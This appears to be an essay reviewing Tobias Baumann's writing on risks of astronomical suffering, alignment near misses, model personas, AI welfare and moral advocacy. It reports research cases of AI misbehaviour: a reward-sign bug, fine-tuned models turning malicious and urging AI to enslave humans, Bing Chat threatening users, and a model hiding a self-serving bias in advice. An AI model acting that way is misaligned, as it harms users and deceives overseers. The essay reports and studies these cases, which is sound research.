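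Baumann argues that preventing certain bad outcomes is less ambitious than giving an AI the whole of human values, especially if those values are complex and fragile. But he allows that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour, in which case the smaller goal would not be much easier. His proposals also include keeping AI from causing suffering as a by-product, which can't be done reliably unless someone can say which processes suffer, one of the hardest questions in the field. Work on threats looks more tractable, since researchers can study bargaining without settling what consciousness is.

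Baumann's strongest argument for working on precautions against s-risks is that they are neglected. Few people worked on AI safety in 2018, and most of them worked on alignment. He adds that a cause isn't neglected if it is likely to attract plenty of money and people later, and he expected this for alignment but not for s-risk precautions. This neglect matters only if alignment research doesn't produce the same precautions anyway.

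### How much alignment already covers

Baumann wrote that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that general methods often serve purposes nobody had in mind. The commenter's examples were a search engine, which answers unrelated queries, and an algorithm for sorting numbers, which can easily be made to sort words.

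Baumann agreed that alignment is general-purpose, and said the two fields would be nearly identical if people aligned an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks. But he expected them to choose human values or some economic goal instead, and conceded that the remaining problem might then no longer be technical. Surrogate goals show how both sides can be right. Developers need alignment methods before they can reliably give an AI any goal, including a surrogate one. But even with those methods, they won't give it a surrogate goal unless somebody has worked out why it would help.

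A second commenter, almost certainly Gloor because he linked to *Suffering-focused AI safety* as his own work, agreed that the coincidence was not obviously striking. He now found most of his ideas from 2016 inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the best alignment approaches, and he disliked many of Baumann's proposals for similar reasons. He preferred research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals, and on using AI safely for a few decisive tasks before anyone tries to specify human values in full.

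Gloor was mainly worried about a near miss, in which alignment works well in some respects but the result is worse than if nobody had tried to align the AI. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no goal involving minds as such, but one designed to fill the universe with happy beings might fill it with miserable ones if its designers got the description of happiness slightly wrong.

Baumann wasn't convinced that this made alignment work dangerous. A completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a by-product or get into conflicts with aligned systems. And even if alignment efforts as a whole had made near misses possible, more work could make them more or less likely depending on how far along the field is, because near misses cannot happen if nobody attempts alignment or if everyone succeeds.

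Gloor has argued separately that people with suffering-focused views should support alignment. An AI indifferent to suffering would probably still expand into space to gather resources, and would create suffering minds wherever they were even slightly useful. A compassionate AI would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid this. The title of his 2017 paper with Kaj Sotala, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reflects both possibilities. From a suffering-focused view, he judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers ignore the worst failures, and very good if they take care to avoid them.

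The disagreement depends on how likely near misses are and how bad they would be. Suppose alignment work prevents an uncontrolled AI in 31 futures out of 100, and that 30 of these contain no suffering while one is a near miss. The work then reduces expected suffering unless the near miss is more than 31 times as bad as an uncontrolled AI. Nobody has good estimates of either the odds or the severity, but on these terms it makes sense to hold, as Gloor does, that alignment is worth supporting and that preventing near misses is worth even more.

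### Evidence on near misses

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a small accident of this kind. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty term, and the model kept writing natural language. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. An accurate signal of what people disliked had become a target, as the near-miss argument predicts. But the mistake was obvious from the output and the researchers could start again, whereas a near miss would be an s-risk only if nobody could correct it.

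In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that unless training guarantees complete agreement with people's values, some value function that training allows leads to the worst outcome. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes, provided people don't value them all equally and consider none of them perfect. One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible outcomes, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is right about three quarters of the outcomes, yet with enough power it will cause the crash.

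The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. In the railway example, if one outcome picked at random gets a random value between 0 and 1, the AI prefers the crash 2.5 per cent of the time. If all four values are random, it prefers the crash 25 per cent of the time. Near misses are therefore safer than complete failures in this toy case. To be worse, they would have to go wrong in a particular direction, as happened when OpenAI's reward changed sign.

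Experiments on newer models suggest that some errors do push models towards malice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of their responses were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The models only produced text and behaved inconsistently, but they became more malicious after training that contained nothing about harming people.

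This also weakens Baumann's assumption that there would be few serious conflicts between alignment and precautions against suffering because people would design AI systems from scratch. Developers train language models instead, and changing one trait can unintentionally change others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies this directly. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, and focuses on spite, sadism and an urge to punish. If an AI ends up misaligned, the Center would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. This is close to Gloor's original idea of a failure that does less harm.

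One of its methods is inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction was to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. The researchers think the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. Later work found that similar prompts could still bring the trait back.

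The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* admits that all this is a bet on powerful AI resembling today's models. It says that heavy optimisation might produce certain traits whatever the persona, or that very advanced systems might have personas unlike anything human.

### A gradual transition

In 2018, Baumann expected the transition to advanced AI to be gradual, spread across many actors and fairly long. He measured its length in subjective time or the number of times the economy doubles, so a transition of only a few calendar years could still count as long if growth became fast enough.

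AI has progressed very quickly in calendar time. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

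AI is also speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this as a reason to shorten their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

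Progress is slower outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters for a field that consists largely of such arguments.

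The essay's description of the transition to advanced AI as "gradual" has held up better than its description of it as "fairly long". Capabilities have grown steadily across several companies, but the whole process may take far fewer years than the essay suggests. Baumann feared that early safety work would be useless if advanced AI was far off or if its design changed completely. A short transition would help his case by making experiments on today's models more likely to apply to the first very powerful ones, but it would also leave little time for the basic questions about suffering and bargaining that he wanted to settle first.

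### Commercial pressure

Baumann also expected companies to pay for alignment, since a powerful AI is not much use if it doesn't reliably do what its users want, but he didn't expect them to pay for precautions against s-risks. The money at stake has grown. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a document on AI safety research priorities, revenues from the most advanced models rose by more than 400 per cent in a year.

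Commercial pressure seems to work best on faults that customers can see. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues asked models for advice while varying details that should not have mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI, and it mostly failed to disclose this influence. A user who sees only one answer cannot notice the bias, and so has no reason to complain or switch to a competitor.

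Baumann's prediction about s-risks has held up better. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which does much of the technical work explicitly aimed at them, was seeking $400,000 in donations to meet its target budget for 2026. Its *Summer Update 2026* reported "very limited capacity" for work on safe Pareto improvements. The center had eight summer fellows, six of them working on personas. Policy work looks similar. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, a post from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes suffering as having received comparatively little attention.

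Malicious personas are a partial exception. Microsoft's Bing Chat briefly threatened its users, and no company wants to sell a chatbot that does that. So developers have a commercial reason to remove some of the traits that worry the Center, at least where customers would notice them. They have much less reason to prepare for threats between future AI systems, or to protect beings who will never be customers.

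## Widening moral concern and the case for putting s-risks first

Precautions against s-risks are worth taking only if s-risks deserve priority. Baumann's case for prioritizing them combines longtermism, a focus on reducing suffering ahead of goals such as human survival or a utopia, and a focus on worst cases. Baumann treats each as a matter of degree and accepts only a moderate version.

Baumann explains the focus on worst cases by comparing a future without severe suffering, a future about as bad as the present, and an s-risk. The focus makes sense if the difference in suffering between the second and third is so much larger than the difference between the first and second that it outweighs the s-risk's lower probability. According to Rozas, Baumann's book puts the probability of an s-risk at 0.001 or more. At a probability of 0.001, an s-risk a million times as bad as the present would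 add a thousand times as much expected suffering as a future certain to resemble the present.

### Small probabilities and worst cases

Critics may call this Pascalian, meaning that it lets huge stakes override tiny probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, which the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses in *Non-Negligible*, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. Almost everyone would refuse, even though any nonzero chance that the stranger is honest makes the expected gain infinite.

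Baumann replies that s-risks are not that unlikely. They could come about in many unrelated ways, so at least one may happen even if each is improbable. They rest on plausible assumptions: technology will probably keep advancing, space colonisation will probably become feasible, and powerful people may not care enough about weaker beings. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale with factory farming.

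The first point is weaker than it looks because the routes to an s-risk are not independent. Twenty independent routes with a probability of 0.5 per cent each would give a combined probability of 9.5 per cent, but if humanity never leaves Earth, or if artificial minds cannot suffer, many of the routes become impossible together. A conclusion that requires several plausible assumptions can also be unlikely, since three independent assumptions with even odds are all true only one time in eight. Even after these corrections, s-risks remain far more likely than the mugger's promise.

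Rozas thinks Baumann overlooks a deeper problem, fanaticism. If expected value is all that matters, any s-risk with a probability above zero becomes the top priority once it is bad enough. Rozas knows of no good alternative theory but suggests working on more likely, less severe risks. That would mean dropping Baumann's requirement that an s-risk be astronomical. Baumann's practical advice is less fanatical than the theory, because he does not recommend devoting all effort to the worst cases.

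He explains why in a mathematical note, *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain and considers several tests for whether the worst ones dominate. They might count as dominant if the worst 1 per cent account for more than half of expected suffering, or if the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is at least 0.75.

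Baumann suggests treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well people cooperate and what they value. The result is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function, so it is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. The two criteria can disagree: when σ is 2, the Gini coefficient is well above 0.75, but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for only about 37 per cent of expected suffering. Their share reaches half when σ is about 2.3, which means that each standard deviation multiplies suffering by about ten.

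Nobody knows the value of σ, and Baumann is not sure that the range of outcomes covers more than about six orders of magnitude. If that range corresponds to six standard deviations, σ is almost exactly at the borderline. He also noted that a few wars cause a large share of all war deaths, but that police forces do not spend all their resources on the worst crimes. He concluded that worst cases deserve a significant share of resources, with the rest going to other outcomes.

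### Influence over the far future

Longtermism faces the objection that nobody can predictably influence the far future. Later generations can reverse most of what people do now, and they will know more about their own problems. In a 2021 interview with the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern spreads, Baumann added that a larger future dilutes each person's influence. He compared animal advocacy in Switzerland and the United States. More is at stake in the larger country, but more people compete for influence there, so the two effects might cancel out.

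The same could be true of the future. If it holds a million times as many people, the stakes are a million times higher, but each person may have only a millionth of the influence. This may be why Baumann says in his 2017 introduction that he does not think the far future is "many orders of magnitude more important".

The effects do not cancel out if some event soon fixes the course of history. Baumann's examples include advanced AI, a lasting world dictatorship and human extinction. He points out that people alive now can influence their successors but not the other way round. He suggests aiming for a better civilisation in one or two centuries, in the hope that this leads to better outcomes later. In the interview he put himself at about 80 per cent on longtermism. He had little doubt that future beings matter as much as present ones, but was less sure that working for them is the best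 way to help.

In his FAQ, Baumann also considers whether to leave s-risks to later generations. He replies that they may start too late or not care enough, and that research done now would help them. But these arguments support research and movement building more than any particular plan for the far future.

### Happiness and the hope that things will go well

People who value happiness highly may prefer to make sure humanity survives. Baumann uses a framework from David Althaus that multiplies how much happiness someone thinks it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering by how much suffering they expect per unit of happiness. Suppose someone thinks it takes ten units of happiness and expects a fifth as much suffering as happiness. The product is two, so expected suffering outweighs expected happiness. Baumann later preferred to ask how much suffering people could prevent, and how much happiness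 they could create, with the same resources. This is a better question for choosing what to work on, because a huge problem may be impossible to change.

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) appeals to a simpler intuition. Few people would think it defensible to accept $100 if it meant someone else would endure an hour of the worst imaginable torture. Vinding suspects that people don't see an equally strong duty to give up money to prevent such torture because they are biased towards excusing inaction.

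In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) describe choosing whether to create a world. There is a 99 per cent chance that everyone in it will be happier than any human has ever been, and a 1 per cent chance that everyone will suffer more than any human ever has. Someone who thinks that 100 days of bliss cannot make up for one day of torture should refuse. Anthis and Paez add that even people who would create the world should allow for the possibility that their moral view is wrong.

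Optimists can reply that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones because many people try to do good and few want to do harm. Baumann partly accepts this, especially if technology makes it easier to get what we want without causing suffering. But people often choose the cheapest solution even when it causes suffering, and someone who takes no pleasure in harm may still find it useful as a threat. A larger population could also suffer more in total even if the average life were better.

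History gives some reason for caution. Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, mentions Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore, who argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed, yet humanity went on to exploit and kill far more animals than before. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. This argument undermines the idea that survival is enough, but a future can fall far short of the best without containing astronomical suffering.

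### From farm animals to artificial minds

Baumann thinks the values of powerful people are probably the most basic influence on the future, which makes moral circle expansion a promising way to prevent s-risks. Farm animals suffer because they are useful and people do not care enough about them. Artificial minds could be in the same position. They might be cheap to create in enormous numbers and do valuable work, yet be so unlike humans that people struggle to empathise with them. People might not even recognise that they were sentient, since there is no reliable test for sentience in systems very different from a brain.

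Baumann imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, to show why artificial sentience might be possible. It is hard to say at what point the brain would stop being sentient. The thought experiment does not prove that the brain would stay sentient, and it provides little evidence about software that does not copy a brain. But Baumann thinks a being may deserve moral concern even if we are not certain it can suffer.

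AI companies now disagree publicly about whether to protect their models' welfare. In October 2026, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported that December in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He fears that models will become very hard to control if they are taught that their welfare matters.

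Suleyman's worry about control does not depend on whether AIs can suffer. If they can, developers may have to choose between their models' welfare and people's safety. The abstract of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises the possibility that the interests of AI systems could even outweigh human interests.

Anthropic's ban shows that a company can take precautions while unsure whether its models are sentient. Baumann's comparison with factory farming suggests that companies would do less. But the ban concerns deliberate cruelty by users. It doesn't address Baumann's main worry, which is suffering that comes with useful work, like that of hens kept in cages to produce eggs.

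### Arguments over moral advocacy

Baumann first published *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* on his cause prioritisation site on 5 July 2017. He uses "moral advocacy" to mean influencing people's values, including indirectly through good work that shows what those values involve. The essay covers concern for animals and artificial minds, suffering-focused ethics, and general altruism.

Baumann thinks even a small amount of concern could prevent a lot of suffering. Most people do not care much about farm animals, but basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter still prevent a large part of their suffering. Advocacy can also help without a detailed forecast, because people who care about suffering can respond to problems that nobody foresees today. But it only works if human values still influence the future, so it could fail if nobody can control advanced AI.

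Paul Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013) argues that spreading values is often zero-sum. If one group promotes its values and its opponents respond by promoting theirs, everyone spends resources and little changes. Baumann answers that values are rarely exact opposites. Hardly anyone loses much when other people start to care about animals, and good arguments help everyone reflect. This reply applies better to moral circle expansion than to suffering-focused ethics, whose supporters compete more directly with people who want to create as much happiness as possible.

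Values may also drift back after a campaign ends, or change mainly because technology changes. Baumann points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism as lasting changes that advocates helped bring about. He is less sure how much they contributed to the abolition of slavery, which might have ended because industry made it obsolete. Anthis and Paez cite historical work that suggests otherwise, since the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament banned it in 1807. Even if today's values do not last, Baumann thinks advocacy could bring in people who later influence AI or other important events within decades.

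Advocacy can also provoke a backlash. In 2017 Baumann thought this unlikely for compassionate values, because no movement existed to oppose them. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) warned that a severe conflict involving altruistic movements could cause an s-risk. He had already warned that more compassion could increase agential s-risks. He suggests promoting suffering-focused ethics alongside moral circle expansion, partly to offset such dangers. Rozas finds the scenarios in which a wider moral circle backfires much less plausible than those in which it helps.

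Vinding describes another way moral circle expansion could backfire. People who come to value a new kind of being may want to create more of them, and some would suffer. He still considers expansion beneficial in expectation (Vinding, *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*).

Anthis and Paez argue that people should make moral circle expansion a priority, whereas Baumann is undecided between moral advocacy and direct work on technology. Anthis and Paez discuss a different risk, that a community might give limited resources to beings that do not deserve moral concern. They reply that people have historically excluded deserving groups far more often than they have included undeserving ones.

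By their own figures, about 87 per cent of American adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can, yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5 to 6 per cent since 1999. People can accept that a being suffers without changing how they treat it, so recognising artificial sentience would not be enough to protect artificial minds.

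*Longtermism and animal advocacy* (Baumann, 2020), first published on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website on 11 November 2020, applies this thinking to the animal movement. Baumann argues that a longtermist should care less about whether a welfare reform happens in 2025 or 2030, and more about whether society eventually gives all sentient beings lasting protection. He therefore thinks the movement should look after its long-term health and avoid becoming too divisive. He would rather it oppose speciesism (discrimination by species) than focus more narrowly on veganism, because it also needs to include wild animals, invertebrates and perhaps artificial minds.

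However, concern for animals may not carry over to artificial minds. In a footnote to the Center for Reducing Suffering version, Baumann says direct advocacy for artificial minds might work better if they will eventually be the most numerous. He suggests combining both kinds of advocacy by promoting concern for all sentient beings. He still sees great value in helping animals now.

### Saving money for later

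*Thoughts on patient philanthropy* is about when to donate. Donors who invest their money can give more later, but safe investments paid so little in 2020 that Baumann thought only risky ones, such as shares, were worthwhile. He assesses these using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that an investor would find as good as the risky one.

One of Baumann's examples is a share portfolio in which half the money is borrowed. In his model, the logarithm of yearly growth has mean μ = 0.02 and standard deviation σ = 0.4, which gives an expected return of 10.5 per cent a year. The certainty equivalent is exp(μ + (1 − γ)σ²/2) − 1, where γ is the donor's risk aversion. For a moderately risk-averse donor (γ = 0.5), it is only about 6 per cent. At γ = 1, it falls to 2 per cent, less than the 3 per cent he calculates for the same donor without borrowing. Borrowing therefore helps only donors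 who can tolerate a lot of risk.

Baumann thought waiting suited people who want to reduce suffering because direct work usually does more good shortly before a danger arrives than long before. Serious s-risks probably require very advanced technology, so they are likely to come later than many extinction risks. There were also few urgent projects to fund in 2020. But s-risk work received so little money that an early donation might achieve more than a later one. He recommended both investing money and spending it on research and movement building.

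Baumann acknowledged that investing would make little sense if advanced AI were about to transform the world. At 6.1 per cent a year, money grows nearly sixfold in 30 years but by only about 13 per cent in two. If AI can replace the best researchers by 2027, as some people forecast, a donor who waits gains little and may miss the best chance to influence how AI develops. Saving could still be worthwhile if s-risks arise long after that transition and money remains useful, but he was unsure about both.

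In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025), another critic, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it themselves. This is a good challenge to donors saving to help the poor, but it is less relevant to s-risks, because animals and minds that do not exist yet cannot invest money themselves.

### Allies and critics

Baumann belongs to a small group of longtermists who focus on suffering. Brian Tomasik drew attention to wild animal suffering and was early to explore how space colonisation and AI might lead to astronomical suffering. Althaus and Gloor argued that people commonly underestimate how much suffering the future contains, partly because they avoid thinking about terrible possibilities. Vinding makes the moral case for prioritising extreme suffering. Baumann draws on all of them, but while he considers work on s-risks valuable, he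 doesn't think it is orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

Baumann also insists on cooperation with people who have other values. Almost everyone agrees that less suffering is better if nothing else changes, so preventing s-risks could be part of a compromise. He opposes trying to halt technological progress, which would antagonize everyone who wants its benefits. He suggests that people focused on suffering might help others prevent extinction, even though it is not their main concern. Cooperation is also practical for this group because it is too small to win a contest over the future by itself.

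People close to the field have received the book warmly. Baumann noted in *New book on s-risks* that the philosophers David Pearce and Oscar Horta endorsed it. Rozas calls it groundbreaking but objects to defining s-risks by total suffering, because a vast population of very good lives could then count as an s-risk. Rozas suggests using average wellbeing or the number of lives that are bad overall, but admits that these measures also have implausible consequences.

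Recent discussion among people working on s-risks focuses more on practical obstacles. Many outsiders associate the work with a narrow set of moral views or think it conflicts with preventing extinction. It is also hard to stay motivated when the goal is abstract and success is invisible. One suggestion is to work towards more concrete goals that other people share, such as keeping sadistic people out of power or improving cooperation between rivals. Progress on these goals is easier to measure, but nobody can yet check how much it reduces the risk of astronomical suffering.
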